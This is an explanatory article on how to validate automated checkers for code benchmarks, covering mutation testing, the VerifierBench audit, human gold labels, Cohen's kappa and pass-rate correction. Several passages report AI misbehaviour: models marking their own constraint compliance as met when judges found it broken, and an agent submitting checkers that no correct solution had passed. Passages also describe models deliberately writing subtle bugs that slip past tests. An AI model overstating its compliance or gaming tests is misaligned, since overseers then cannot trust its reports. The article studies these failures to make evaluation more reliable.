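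Gozel also looked for the opposite problem by trying to trace each hidden test to a sentence in the task description. Two tests had no such sentence, one requiring the function to leave its input unmodified and the other requiring a type error for certain inputs. Gozel noticed this only after the main experiment, but had stored all the generated programs and regraded them without those tests. The number of programs that had fooled the evaluation stayed the same.

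Removing the test for unmodified input did change the scores, because every program, correct or broken, had passed it. The average share of hidden tests passed on one task fell from 0.68 to 0.52 in the first run. Gozel suggests counting only "reachable" tests, those that some wrong program fails while passing all the visible ones. Twelve of the thirteen hidden tests were reachable.

### Mutation testing

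Mutation testing produces known-bad examples automatically. A tool makes one small change to a correct program, such as replacing `<` with `<=` or deleting a function call, and runs the tests on the result, called a mutant. The tests kill the mutant if at least one of them fails; otherwise, it survives. The mutation score is the share of mutants killed.

For example, deleting `.lower()` from the reference solution above gives this mutant:

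```python
def mutant(text):
    return sorted(set(text.split()))
```

The corrected checker still doesn't test the lower-case requirement. Its only input, `"the cat the dog"`, has no capital letters, so the mutant returns the right three words and passes. Adding the input `"The cat the dog"` makes the mutant fail, because it returns four words, with `The` and `the` as separate entries.

Some mutants should survive. Changing `.split()` to `.split(None)` gives an equivalent mutant, which behaves exactly like the original on every input, so no test could kill it. Changing `sorted` to `list` alters the order of the words, which the task allows, so a checker that kills this mutant is too strict.

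Kiele, Saad and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Rule-Based Mutation Testing*, cite estimates that 5% to 20% of mutants are equivalent, and no general method can identify them all. They also ran the rule-based tool mutmut on HumanEval's 164 reference solutions. Of the 1,778 mutants that ran properly, the original tests killed 1,473, or 83%. The larger HumanEval+ test suite killed 126 of the 305 survivors. The other 179 were equivalent or too subtle for either suite.

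Mechanical changes are mostly easy to catch, which probably helps explain how fewer than eight tests per problem could score 83%. Kiele and colleagues also gave Gemini 3.1 Pro each problem with its reference solution and original tests, and asked it to write a subtle bug that the tests would miss. For 144 of the 164 problems, its program passed all the original tests and failed HumanEval+. When the model couldn't see the tests, it succeeded on only 20. With up to three attempts and feedback from running the code, it succeeded on 161. A mutation score therefore depends heavily on how the mutants are made.

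Across HumanEval and MBPP, a similar benchmark, 65 of Gemini's mutants passed even the larger suites. One of the researchers read them all and judged 49 to be real bugs, nine to be equivalent and seven to depend on ambiguous task descriptions. The line between a bug and an ambiguity is debatable. For example, one of the 49 passes because the tests for a substring-counting function don't include an empty substring, and the right count for that case isn't obvious.

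Mutation testing also assumes that the original program is correct. *Do Coverage and Mutation Scores of LLM-Generated Test Suites Correlate* (Zhao, Zhou and Cohen, 2026) gives the example of a buggy Java method that compares text and reports that `"abc"` and another kind of text object with the same three letters are unequal. A model that saw this code wrote a test requiring the wrong answer. Mutation testing starts by excluding tests that fail on the original program, so it would exclude a test requiring the right answer and can't reveal a wrong reference solution.

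The mutation score is informative if the original code is correct, at least for comparing models. Zhao and colleagues had 11 models write tests for 318 Java methods with known bugs, using the corrected code. The correlation between mutation score and the share of real bugs caught was 0.86 across models, but weak among test suites from a single model.

### VerifierBench and its audit

Benchmark authors usually have a reference solution they can run through the checker. An agent that writes its own checker, for example to filter training data, has to work out for itself what a correct solution looks like. *VerifierBench* (Yin, Chen and colleagues, October 2026) measures how well language models do this on 222 tasks. In 95 of them, the checker judges which functions an agent called and with what arguments. In another 80, it judges how the agent acted in a simulated environment, such as a shop's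 order system, and the state it left behind. The remaining 47 are code fixes from SWE-bench Verified. For each task, the model gets the same instructions and environment as a solver and writes one checker.

The researchers then run the checkers on 4,993 hidden cases, about 22 per task. The 1,566 valid cases are the 222 reference solutions, 840 variants that differ only in presentation, and 504 that use a different implementation or route. The 3,427 invalid cases are 798 attacks and 2,629 ordinary errors, such as partial solutions and near misses.

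To make sure the labels were reliable, Yin and colleagues first audited the cases, along with the checkers that came with the source benchmarks. The audit has six steps:

1. **Replay:** run the source benchmark's checker on every case and compare its verdict with the intended label. The researchers settled disagreements by going back to the task's requirements.
2. **Repeatability:** run it again from the same starting state. The verdict must not change.
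3. **Provenance:** link every verdict to the exact version of the case and checker that produced it, so that old results can't slip in.
4. **Consistency:** look for cases that give the checker identical information but have opposite labels, which no checker could get right.
5. **Trivial baselines:** confirm that the cases expose checkers that always accept, always reject or accept only the reference.
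6. **Mutation testing:** change one condition in the source checker. At least one case must then get a different verdict.

The mutation step changes the checker rather than the solutions, the reverse of the usual procedure. In SWE-CC's checker for commit summaries, for example, only a summary of exactly 71 characters would reveal a change from `<=` to `<`. The researchers made 1,410 such changes, and the cases exposed all of them. But they defined the changes by hand, so the result covers only the kinds of mistake they thought of. A case could also pass all six steps if its label and source checker were wrong in the same way.

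### Faults in published checkers

The audit began with 267 tasks and removed 45 because of faults in the source benchmarks. Of these, 35 came from Terminal-Bench, which tests agents on command-line tasks. Its parser, the code that reads the test output, counted skipped tests as passes. Test frameworks may skip a test because something it needs is missing, so a skipped test is no evidence that the solution works.

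Yin and colleagues dropped two other Terminal-Bench tasks. In one, a checker looked for an alert in a web browser and treated its absence as success, even when the browser had failed to start. In the other, repeated runs on the same case gave opposite verdicts.

Five function-calling tasks had answer keys that conflicted with the tasks' rules about default arguments. In three SWE-bench tasks, the parser incorrectly parsed the characters `<-` in the output as a test result. A report containing no tests also received full credit, so a patch that did nothing could pass.

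### Checkers that reject everything

VerifierBench's main score combines the two rates from the first section, in percent and averaged over tasks:

$$\text{score} = \text{true positive rate} + \text{true negative rate} - 100$$

A checker that always accepts or always rejects scores 0, and so on average does one that guesses. A perfect checker scores 100.

Yin and colleagues ran 19 models in the same scaffold. The scores ranged from 10.6 to 62.1, with GPT-6 Astra highest. Depending on the model, the checkers accepted 21.1% to 70.2% of valid solutions and rejected 79.2% to 96.3% of invalid ones. They accepted 0.8% to 13.6% of the attacks. The checkers wrongly rejected valid solutions mainly on the environment and code tasks, where they accepted 27.7% and 40.2% of valid solutions on average across models, compared with 79.2% on function-call tasks.

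In the nine models for which the researchers analysed individual verdicts, 87.9% to 96.0% of false rejections came from checkers that rejected every case of their task, valid or not. A checker usually accepts a solution only if the solution meets every condition in the checker's code, so one mistaken condition can rule out all the valid solutions. The benchmark's design probably adds to the effect, because many valid cases are close variants of the reference solution and tend to fail the same condition. With more varied cases, some of these checkers might have accepted a few.

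A checker that rejects everything has a true negative rate of 100%, which distorts the averages. In one run, GPT-6 Astra's checkers accepted an average of 64.0% of valid solutions and rejected 95.0% of invalid ones, but 75 of the 222 checkers rejected everything. The other 147 must have accepted about 97% of valid solutions and rejected about 92% of invalid ones. Most of the checkers worked well and about a third were useless, although the averages alone could suggest that all of them were slightly too strict.

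### Why the agents' own tests missed this

The agents could test their checkers on solutions they wrote themselves. Yin and colleagues read 16 faulty checkers by GPT-6 Astra, and the logs of it writing them, to find out why this hadn't helped. They chose these checkers to explain known failures, so the sample doesn't show how common each cause is.

For eight of the checkers, the agent's test solutions shared the checker's mistaken assumption. One task asked for a fix to Django, a web framework, and the checker rejected any patch that changed a file named `__init__.py`. The agent probably wanted to stop patches from tampering with the tests, because the same line also banned the test configuration file `conftest.py`. But many ordinary source files are named `__init__.py`, and all four valid patches edited one. The agent's own test patch edited `query.py` and passed, so the agent didn't notice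 the mistake. In three other runs on this task, GPT-6 Astra wrote checkers that accepted all four valid patches and rejected all ten invalid ones, so the ban wasn't needed to catch the invalid patches.

Another model, Qwen3.7 Plus, wrote a checker with a similar flaw. An optional argument had the default value "insertion", but the checker treated a missing argument as an empty string. The model's valid test solutions all supplied the argument, so they didn't expose the error. Of the nine hidden valid cases, the checker rejected the four that omitted the argument and accepted the other five.

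GPT-6 Astra submitted its other eight checkers even though no correct solution had passed the complete version of any of them during development. One task involved an order with three office items. The checker recognised office items from a list of keywords that included "headset" but not "headphones", so it counted only two and rejected all nine valid cases. Testing it on wrong solutions couldn't have revealed the fault, because a checker that rejects everything also rejects every wrong solution. In its final message for each of the eight, the agent acknowledged that it hadn't finished testing valid solutions.

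Exploring the environment and testing the checker counted toward the same limit of 20 runs per task, which was part of the problem. At low reasoning effort, GPT-6 Astra exceeded this limit on 4 of the 127 tasks where it applied, and at high effort on 77. Its overall score barely changed (59.5 against 59.0).

Running a correct solution can help a lot when building a checker. In a task about exchanging a pair of earbuds, Claude Opus 4.8 carried out the exchange in one scaffold, recorded the resulting state and built it into its checker, which accepted all nine valid cases. In another scaffold, the same model based its checker on an exchange it had never managed to run, and that checker accepted none of the valid cases. Both checkers rejected all eight invalid cases.

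Agents can also write tests that are too lenient. In *TestSuiteBench*, Egashira, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues (2026) gave agents written specifications for 165 open-source applications and asked for a full test suite for each. They then ran each suite against mutants of the application, 74 on average, each built to break a single requirement. The best model, Claude Opus 5, wrote suites that caught only 55.5% of the mutants, although 96.1% of its tests passed on the reference program. One specification requires a `run` command to accept several file paths. A weaker model's test supplied only one path, so it missed a mutant that ignored the second.

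Scoring partly explains the contrast with VerifierBench. Before counting killed mutants, Egashira and colleagues discard every test that fails on the reference program or gives different results in three runs. An agent without a reference program can't filter its tests this way. If 4% of the tests in a suite of 600 were invalid, about 24 would reject a correct program, so a checker that required every test to pass would reject it too.

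### A harness that passed its own tests

The software around a checker needs the same scrutiny as the checker. *Separating Automation Gains from Agent Contributions in AI-Assisted Model Validation* (Ahmadi Achachlouei, 2026) describes a harness for measuring whether AI agents help banks validate their credit-risk models. Three earlier versions of the harness passed all of their own checks (15 of 15, 41 of 41 and 62 of 62) but had nine defects in total.

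In one version, the step that compared a program with the reference never ran the program, so every comparison passed. Testing that step on a single known-bad program would have exposed the fault. In another, the program under test reused the reference's code, so any mistakes in that code would have appeared in both and gone undetected. A third version left missing answers out of the calculation instead of counting them as misses, which would have made an agent that failed to answer look better.

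Ahmadi Achachlouei then wrote sixteen mutants that recreate the nine defects, and the current version rejects all of them. Three survived until the harness had new checks aimed at them, so the perfect result shows only that these particular defects are unlikely to return unnoticed. The harness also searches the material it shows to agents for words that would give away the answers, but three reworded hints still passed all 64 current checks. Ahmadi Achachlouei had found all nine original defects by reviewing the harness with the help of AI, not through its test suite.

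## Human review and blind gold labels

Known-good and known-bad examples test a checker only on the cases its author thought of. To measure how often the checker is right about code that models actually submit, people have to decide whether each submission in a sample meets the constraint and compare their decisions with the checker's. A human decision treated as correct in this comparison is called a gold label.

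Suppose reviewers label 100 submissions for "return the list sorted" and find 80 correct and 20 wrong. The checker accepts 76 of the 80 and rejects 14 of the 20, so its true positive rate is 0.95 and its true negative rate is 0.70. Both rates are calculated from the reviewers' labels, so labeling errors can make them inaccurate.

### Three kinds of blindness

Blind review hides information that could sway the person labelling. Hiding the checker's verdict, for example, prevents anchoring. A reviewer who knows that code failed will keep looking for a bug, but will check code marked as passing more quickly. The labels then agree with the verdicts too often, and the checker seems more accurate than it is. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026) acknowledges this problem in its test of a language-model judge, where people entered their labels on a form that also showed the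 judge's verdict.

Hiding each reviewer's label from the others keeps their mistakes independent. If one reviewer can see another's answer, high agreement may only mean that one deferred to the other.

Hiding from reviewers which model wrote the code prevents bias for or against that model. A reviewer might assume that an odd line is deliberate if it comes from a strong model but a mistake if it comes from a weak one. This bias is most harmful when the labels are used to compare models, because it affects each model's results differently.

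Reviewers may need to be blinded to a model's comments on its own work as well as to its name. Kruthof (2026), in *Constraint Adherence Under Iterative Pressure in Multi-Turn LLM Ideation*, tested whether models keep to the constraints of a research brief, such as a budget cap, while a user repeatedly asks for improvements. Kruthof hid the model's name, the experimental condition and the automated scores from the human raters, and removed the closing checklist in which each model assessed its own compliance. In 229 cases, a checklist mentioned a constraint that an automated judge considered stretched or broken, and the model had marked it as met in 223 of them. In code, a docstring that promises not to modify the input could mislead a reviewer in the same way.

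### Reading a checker or labelling solutions

"Human validation" can mean reading the checker's code to judge whether it matches the written constraint, or labelling solutions without seeing the checker and then comparing those labels with its verdicts. Only labelling solutions gives a true positive rate and a true negative rate, because a mistake in the checker's code might affect every submission or none, depending on what the models write.

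The SWE-CC checker for past-tense commit summaries accepts verbs that end in "-ed". Dang and colleagues compared its verdicts with a reader's and found 14 disagreements, 13 of which were false passes with the same cause. Each of these summaries began with Django's standard prefix, "Fixed" and a ticket number, and continued in the imperative, but the checker counted "Fixed" as the past-tense verb. Someone reviewing only the code could miss this error, because the "-ed" rule looks like a sensible approximation.

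The 99.6% agreement in that comparison doesn't determine the true negative rate, which also depends on how many of the 3,661 commits really were in the wrong tense. The checker caught 90% of them if there were 130, but only half if there were 26.

Labelling solutions takes a lot of work. Fifty labels for each of SWE-CC's 823 checkers would mean more than 41,000 in total, and some rules apply so rarely that there would be no solutions to label. Reading a checker's code takes less work and also covers situations that no submission has reached yet.

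### The SWE-CC audit

Dang and colleagues had two annotators with professional software experience read 150 of the 823 checkers. A random sample would have included almost no checkers from the smallest projects, so the researchers set a minimum number per project and corrected for this when estimating the overall rate. Of the 150, 53 were exact and 97 were approximate.

For each checker, the annotators had the original sentence from the project's documentation, the code and its test cases. They answered four questions:

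- Does the code match the rule, without being stricter or looser?
- Does the precondition select the right things?
- Does the checker give the right result on its test cases and on any realistic patch the annotator can think of?
- Is the checker's label as exact or approximate correct?

Annotators then accepted or rejected the checker as a whole. The guidelines allowed about five minutes per checker and required them to reject any they couldn't decide on. The guidelines also limited each sitting to two hours, on the grounds that reviewers become more likely to accept checkers as they tire.

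Claude Opus 5, which wrote the checkers, had already reviewed all of them against the same criteria. The annotators did not see its verdicts or each other's. They did see whether each checker was labeled "exact" or "approximate", and they agreed most on that question (Cohen's kappa 0.93). Some of that agreement may come from anchoring on the label.

Of the 150 checkers, one annotator accepted 135 and the other accepted 128. Both accepted 127 and both rejected 14, so they agreed on 141, or 94.0%. After weighting by project, the average acceptance rate was 87.2%, with a 95% confidence interval from 82.1% to 92.3%. Counting only checkers that both annotators accepted lowers the rate to 83.7%.

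The most common fault was a precondition that was too broad. For example, one scikit-learn policy requires every estimator (a class that learns from data) to inherit from a particular base class. Its checker treats any new class with a `fit` method as an estimator, so it could report a violation in a class that the policy doesn't cover. Dang and colleagues list this as a known limit of the checker.

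The released benchmark still contains the checkers rejected in the audit, because none were repaired or removed afterward. The annotators don't maintain these projects, and a maintainer might read some of the rules differently.

### Agreement beyond chance

Two reviewers who accept nearly everything will agree most of the time even if they decide at random. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

$$\kappa = \frac{\text{observed agreement} - \text{chance agreement}}{1 - \text{chance agreement}}$$

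Chance agreement is how often two annotators would agree if each kept the same acceptance rate but chose at random. In the SWE-CC audit, the annotators accepted 90.0% and 85.3% of the checkers. At random, they would both accept 0.900 × 0.853 = 76.8% and both reject 0.100 × 0.147 = 1.5%, so chance agreement is 78.3%. Their observed agreement was 94.0%. Kappa is the share of the possible agreement beyond chance that they achieved, which is (0.940 − 0.783) / (1 − 0.783), or 0.72.

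A reader who knows only the agreement and kappa can work backwards:

$$\text{chance agreement} = \frac{\text{observed agreement} - \kappa}{1 - \kappa} = \frac{0.94 - 0.72}{1 - 0.72} \approx 0.79$$

The small difference from 0.783 comes from rounding kappa.

In Kruthof's study of research proposals, simple programs checked constraints that contain a number, such as a budget limit. The programs agreed with the human labels 94.2% of the time, slightly more often than the SWE-CC annotators agreed with each other. But kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was only 0.16.

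| | Observed agreement | Chance agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-CC, annotator against annotator | 94.0% | 78% | 0.72 |
| Kruthof, checker against human labels | 94.2% | 93% | 0.16 |

The published figures for the 172-item comparison are precise enough to reconstruct the counts. One side flagged 11 items as not satisfied, and the other flagged only one of those 11. The humans almost certainly flagged the 11, because the checkers flagged only 0.5% of items in a larger comparison. So the checkers caught about one problem in eleven. A program that accepted everything would have agreed with the humans on 93.6% of items.

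Part of the gap may come from different standards. The raters could mark a constraint as "stretched", whereas a number is either within a limit or not. The raters also disagreed with each other on these constraints; their average pairwise kappa was 0.46.

A reported kappa is worth recomputing when the paper gives the counts. In *SciCodePile* (Sun, Fan and colleagues, 2026), two reviewers checked the tests for 40 of the benchmark's 200 scientific programming tasks. They rated 34 test suites as fully matching the task and six as having minor issues, and agreed on 38 of the 40. The paper reports a kappa of about 0.92, but if each reviewer's ratings split roughly 34 to 6, chance agreement is 0.745 and kappa is only about 0.80, which is still good agreement.

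Kappa also depends on the share of submissions that are correct. The checker with a true positive rate of 0.95 and a true negative rate of 0.70 has a kappa of 0.65 against the gold labels if half the submissions are correct, but only 0.50 if 95% are correct. The two rates are more useful than kappa for judging a checker.

### What faulty checkers do to a headline figure

If 13% of a benchmark's checkers are faulty, the headline figure could be wrong by up to 13 percentage points, but the error is usually smaller. Zheng, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *UniCode*, a benchmark of automatically generated contest problems, give a simple model of this. Let α be the share of faulty tasks, p the model's success rate on sound tasks and e its success rate on faulty ones. The observed pass rate q is then

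$$q = (1-\alpha)\,p + \alpha\,e$$

If a fraction α of the tasks are faulty, and a model passes a fraction p of the sound tasks and e of the faulty ones, its measured score q differs from p by α(e − p). The error therefore can't exceed α in size. For example, if 6% of tasks are faulty and a model passes 80% of the sound tasks and 50% of the faulty ones, it scores 78.2%, which is 1.8 points too low.

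The same formula gives a rough range for SWE-CC's published violation rate of 43.1%. Suppose the faulty checkers produced 12.8% of the verdicts. If they always reported a violation, the rate on the sound checkers would be 34.7%. If they always reported compliance, it would be 49.4%.

Both extremes are unlikely, since a faulty checker can still be right about most runs. The true rate is probably somewhat below 43.1%, because a checker with an overly broad precondition can report violations in unrelated work.

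The 12.8% is the weak point in this calculation because the audit counted each checker once, although some policies applied in nearly every run and 304 never applied. A checker that selects too much also tends to produce more verdicts than a sound one. If the faulty checkers produced 20% of the verdicts, the range would widen to between 29% and 54%. Labelling a random sample of individual verdicts would avoid having to guess that share.

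Faulty checkers can distort comparisons less than they distort the headline figure. Giving agents the policies in a local file raised compliance by about 8.7 points. If the faulty checkers' verdicts didn't change at all, the gain on the sound checkers would be about 10 points.

### Correcting a pass rate

With a checker's true positive rate (TPR) and true negative rate (TNR), one can estimate how many submissions are really correct. Let p now be the share of all submissions that are correct. The checker accepts a share TPR of the correct ones and a share 1 − TNR of the wrong ones, so the observed pass rate is

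$$q = \text{TPR}\cdot p + (1-\text{TNR})(1-p)$$

Solving for p gives

$$p = \frac{q + \text{TNR} - 1}{\text{TPR} + \text{TNR} - 1}$$

This is the Rogan–Gladen estimator, which dates from 1978 and estimates how common a condition is from the results of an imperfect test. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) derives it for language-model judges, and the same algebra applies to any checker that returns pass or fail.

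If a model passes 72% of the time under the checker from the start of this section, then

$$p = \frac{0.72 + 0.70 - 1}{0.95 + 0.70 - 1} = \frac{0.42}{0.65} \approx 0.65$$

The checker's leniency towards wrong code outweighs its false rejections, so the model's score is about seven points too high.

VerifierBench multiplies the denominator, TPR + TNR − 1, by 100 and uses the result as its score. Dividing by 0.65 turns an error of one point in q into an error of about 1.5 points in p. When the denominator is close to zero, the checker accepts correct and wrong code at nearly the same rate, and the correction becomes useless.

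The two rates are themselves estimates, which is usually the larger problem. In the example, the true negative rate comes from only 20 wrong submissions. The table shows how uncertainty in that rate affects the result when q and the true positive rate are held fixed.

| Wrong submissions in the gold sample | Rejected | 95% interval for TNR | Corrected pass rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 14 | 0.48 to 0.85 | 0.47 to 0.71 |
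| 200 | 140 | 0.63 to 0.76 | 0.61 to 0.68 |

With 20 wrong submissions, the corrected figure could range from just under half to nearly the uncorrected 72%. The full uncertainty is larger, because q and the true positive rate are also estimated from samples.

Simulation can combine these sources of uncertainty. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), researchers used GPT-5.4 to judge whether pairs of comments on scientific papers were similar. In a labelled sample, it had correctly identified 61 of 70 similar pairs and 91 of 94 dissimilar ones. The researchers drew both rates 10,000 times from distributions based on those counts, resampled the papers each time, and applied the formula. They used the middle 95% of the results as the confidence interval.

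Small samples can also give impossible results. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* measured how often models recommended items that exist in a given catalogue. For films, the gold sample contained only three items from outside the catalogue, and three of the four corrected rates were negative.

Correcting scores can make a comparison between two conditions inconclusive. In *Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer* (2026), two conditions differed by 11.3 percentage points under an automatic scorer. Correcting the score for each condition reduced the difference to 3.2 points, with an interval from −14.6 to +19.7, so it was unclear which condition scored higher.

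Wrong submissions are especially scarce for strong models. If a model is right 90% of the time, reviewers need to label about 200 random submissions to find 20 wrong ones. Labelling mostly submissions that the checker rejected, in order to find more wrong ones, lowers the measured true positive rate and raises the measured true negative rate unless the calculation weights the submissions to undo the selection. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) proposes how to divide the labelling between positive and negative cases to make the confidence interval as short as possible.

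The correction also assumes that the rates measured on the gold sample apply to the submissions being scored. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) notes that the same rates can be used for several models only if the judge's error rates don't depend on the model. That assumption is doubtful for code, since stronger models probably make subtler mistakes. If the true negative rate for a new model were 0.50 instead of 0.70, the corrected pass rate in the example would fall from 0.65 to 0.49.

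A related method avoids reusing rates across models. It takes the share of correct solutions in a random, human-labelled sample of the model's own submissions, then adjusts for the difference between the checker's pass rates on the sample and on all submissions. Suppose reviewers find 66% of the sample correct, while the checker passes 75% of the sample and 72% of all submissions. The sample seems slightly easier than average, so the simplest version of the method subtracts the three-point difference and estimates 63%. The full version (PPI++) multiplies the difference by a weight chosen to reduce the variance before subtracting it. Both versions require new human labels for each model.

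### How engineers reviewed SWE-bench

Most reviews of coding benchmarks, like the SWE-CC audit, examine the tasks and their tests instead of labelling solutions. OpenAI has organised three large reviews of this kind.

| | Building SWE-bench Verified, 2024 | Audit of SWE-bench Verified, February 2026 | Audit of SWE-Bench Pro, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks reviewed by people | 1,699 | 138 of 500 | 286 of 731 |
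| Selection | problems from SWE-bench | OpenAI's o3 model did not solve them consistently in 64 runs | an automated filter flagged them |
| Engineers per task | three | at least six | five |
| Handling of doubtful cases | each expert reviewed independently | another team rechecked every reported issue | engineers escalated disagreements |
| Result | 500 tasks kept | 59.4% of those reviewed had material flaws | engineers judged 34.1% of the benchmark broken |

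The February audit covered only the SWE-bench Verified tasks that a strong model often failed, so the 59.4% doesn't apply to the whole benchmark. That percentage amounts to 82 tasks, which means at least 16% of the 500 had flaws that remained after three experts reviewed each task in 2024. The later reviewers had an advantage because they could use a strong model's repeated failures to identify suspicious tasks.

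Reviewing only tasks that models fail finds more faults per hour but distorts the estimate of the overall fault rate. In UniCode, experts found 2 of 113 problems invalid in one review, and 9 of 115 in another that covered only problems no model had solved. Selecting tasks this way can also miss tests that are too lenient, because models pass them.

The July audit, OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, compared how engineers and AI agents identified broken tasks in SWE-Bench Pro, a harder benchmark that OpenAI had recommended in February. After the automated filter had flagged 286 tasks, agents investigated each one several times. They could run the tests, search the repository and study failed attempts by models. A researcher then read their summaries and made the final decision. This process marked 200 tasks as broken, or 27.4% of the benchmark. The engineers separately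 reviewed the same 286 tasks and marked 249 as broken, or 34.1%.

"Not broken" was never the engineers' most common label for a flagged task, so the gap comes from tasks that the agent-assisted review cleared. OpenAI interprets this as caution by the agents. Alternatively, the engineers may have been too strict. A requirement that seems missing from the prompt may be clear from conventions in the surrounding code, which the agents could search.

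The largest difference between the reviews supports OpenAI's interpretation. Engineers said the main problem was tests that miss part of the requested feature for 9.4% of the benchmark, compared with 4.1% for the agents. Repository conventions have little to do with whether a test covers the feature.

The engineers' review was only partly blind. Each engineer formed a judgment from the problem statement, the tests and the gold patch before seeing the automated analysis. But they assigned their final labels after seeing it, so it could have influenced them. Their labels matched the analysis on the category of fault in 74% of cases, and agreement might have been lower if the labels had been fully blind.

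The engineers probably also knew that a filter had flagged every task they reviewed, which could have led them to expect faults. Mixing in some unflagged tasks would have tested for this and shown how many faults the filter missed among the other 445 tasks, which the engineers never reviewed. OpenAI estimates that about 30% of the whole benchmark is broken.

### What a majority vote hides

When reviewers disagree, the simplest solution is to take the majority label. This works well if each reviewer is usually right. Three independent reviewers who are each right 90% of the time produce a correct majority 97% of the time.

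Majority voting works badly for faults that most reviewers miss. If each of three reviewers independently has a 40% chance of noticing a subtle bug, a majority notices it only 35% of the time, less often than a single reviewer. At least one of them notices it 78% of the time. With code, a counterexample is often a better way to settle the question than a vote. If one reviewer produces an input on which the program gives the wrong answer, that reviewer is right, even if the other two accepted the program.

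A majority vote also hides differences in strictness. Three raters labeled each of Kruthof's proposals, and the gold label for each constraint was the median of their labels. On one set of 55 proposals, the raters found 31, 46 and 86 violations. The median discards any violation that only the strictest rater reported, whether or not it was real.

The order of the calculation can change the result. Kruthof's raters gave lower adherence scores to proposals written under pressure to improve. The drop was 1.11 points on a five-level scale when Kruthof took the median of the raters' overall scores, and 1.01 when he took the median label for each constraint first.

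A split vote may also mean that the constraint is ambiguous. If three of five engineers think a task implies a requirement and two don't, recording only the majority label makes the task look clear. Publishing the individual labels lets others exclude such tasks.

### When the gold label is wrong

Reviewers who all agree can still share a misreading of the task, and the material they work from can mislead them. For example, some of HumanEval's reference solutions contain errors. Labels also depend on what the reviewers could see. Of 486 constraints labelled by both, Kruthof's raters found 61 not fully satisfied, while an automated judge found 26. The judge had also read the models' closing checklists, which the raters had not, and may have found fewer because it relied on claims of compliance in them.

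A few wrong gold labels can make a good checker look bad when wrong code is rare. Suppose 900 of 1,000 submissions are correct and a checker classifies all 1,000 correctly. The reviewers label 2% of the correct submissions as wrong and 10% of the wrong ones as correct. They therefore label 108 submissions as wrong, of which 18 are correct. The checker accepts those 18, so its measured true negative rate is 83% instead of 100%.

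The same applies to comparisons between models or prompts. *Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer* reports how many of its 600 labels would have to change to erase each difference it found. The counts for three comparisons were 7, 21 and 50. Labelling mistakes could easily produce a difference that depends on seven labels.

Reviewers can correct some of these errors by rechecking every case where the gold label and the checker disagree. But if they recheck only those cases, they can only move labels toward the checker's verdicts, and any mistakes they share with the checker will go uncorrected. Rechecking a random sample of the agreements as well gives an estimate of how many shared mistakes remain.

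## Wrong code that passes

A false pass occurs when no test separates a wrong program from a correct one. The tests may cover too few inputs, omit edge cases, compare outputs too loosely, or lack an input large enough to slow down an inefficient program. The reference solution may also contain the same mistake as the program being graded. Faults in the harness can have the same effect, as when Terminal-Bench's parser counted skipped tests as passes.

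### A HumanEval problem in full

HumanEval's problem 58 asks for the elements that two lists have in common. The model sees this prompt:

```python
def common(l1: list, l2: list):
    """Return sorted unique common elements for two lists.
    >>> common([1, 4, 3, 34, 653, 2, 5], [5, 7, 1, 5, 9, 653, 121])
    [1, 5, 653]
    >>> common([5, 3, 2, 8], [3, 2])
    [2, 3]
    """
```

Liu, Xia and colleagues (2023), in *Is Your Code Generated by ChatGPT Really Correct?*, discuss a wrong solution that ChatGPT wrote for this problem. In essence, it was:

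```python
    shared = list(set(l1).intersection(set(l2)))
    shared.sort()
    return list(set(shared))
```

The first two lines already produce the right answer. The last line converts the sorted list into a set and back, perhaps to make sure there are no duplicates. But Python sets have no guaranteed order, so the sorting may be lost.

The original hidden tests are the two docstring examples and two more cases:

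```python
def check(candidate):
    assert candidate([1, 4, 3, 34, 653, 2, 5], [5, 7, 1, 5, 9, 653, 121]) == [1, 5, 653]
    assert candidate([5, 3, 2, 8], [3, 2]) == [2, 3]
    assert candidate([4, 3, 2, 8], [3, 2, 4]) == [2, 3, 4]
    assert candidate([4, 3, 2, 8], []) == []
```

The wrong solution passes all four tests because of how Python stores small sets. The standard version of Python gives a small set eight slots, numbered 0 to 7. It puts each whole number in the slot that matches its remainder after division by 8, then lists the elements in slot order. The numbers 2, 3 and 4 go into slots 2, 3 and 4, so they come out in order. In the first test, 5 and 653 both have remainder 5. Since 5 already occupies slot 5, Python puts 653 in another slot, which happens to be slot 6, so these numbers also come out in order.

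Liu and colleagues added the input `[6, 8, 1], [6, 8, 1]`. Here 8 has remainder 0 and goes into the first slot, so the function returns `[8, 1, 6]` instead of `[1, 6, 8]` and fails the test.

More tests wouldn't necessarily have caught this. If the common elements are all between 0 and 7, they always come out sorted, so a thousand tests of that kind would all pass. A looser comparison, such as one that sorts the output first, would also have hidden the bug, because the checker would no longer test the order. Sorting was the right fix for the `distinct_words` checker earlier because that task doesn't specify an order.

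These tests also can't detect slow code. A solution that compares every element of one list with every element of the other takes about n² steps for lists of length n, but with only four numbers in each list, the delay is too short to notice. The slowness makes the solution wrong only if the task sets a time limit.

Wrong programs that pass some tests can be hard to spot by reading. In *The Counterfeit Conundrum*, Gu, Li and colleagues (2024) collected wrong programs that had passed weak checks. Most had a flawed algorithm, ignored a detail of the specification or missed a corner case. The researchers mixed them with an equal number of correct programs and asked models to judge each one. GPT-3.5 and two open models classified about 60% of the programs correctly and GPT-4 about 80%, compared with 50% for guessing. Current models are much stronger, but the result helps explain why benchmark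 authors turned to better tests instead of asking a model to read the code.

### How EvalPlus added tests

Liu and colleagues built EvalPlus, a tool that automatically finds inputs like `[6, 8, 1]`, and used it to turn HumanEval into HumanEval+. They showed that weak tests were inflating the scores of nearly every coding model.

EvalPlus first gives ChatGPT the reference solution and a few existing tests, and asks it for inputs that might expose mistakes. This yields about 30 seed inputs per problem. Generating thousands of inputs this way would be slow and expensive, so the tool makes the rest by mutation. It picks an existing input and changes it according to its type, for example by adding 1 to a number, repeating an item in a list or removing part of a string. The tool adds each valid new input to the pool, where it can be mutated again.

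Some mutated inputs, such as a negative length, make no sense for the task. For 83 of the 164 problems, the researchers wrote conditions that inputs must meet, such as `n > 0`, and EvalPlus discards inputs that violate them.

The tool then runs the reference solution and the model's program on each input and compares the results, a method known as differential testing. The outputs must match exactly, except that decimal numbers may differ by up to one millionth, unless the problem specifies another tolerance. The program may take up to four times as long as the reference on each input, or 200 milliseconds if that is longer. This per-input limit replaces HumanEval's limit of three seconds for the whole set of tests.

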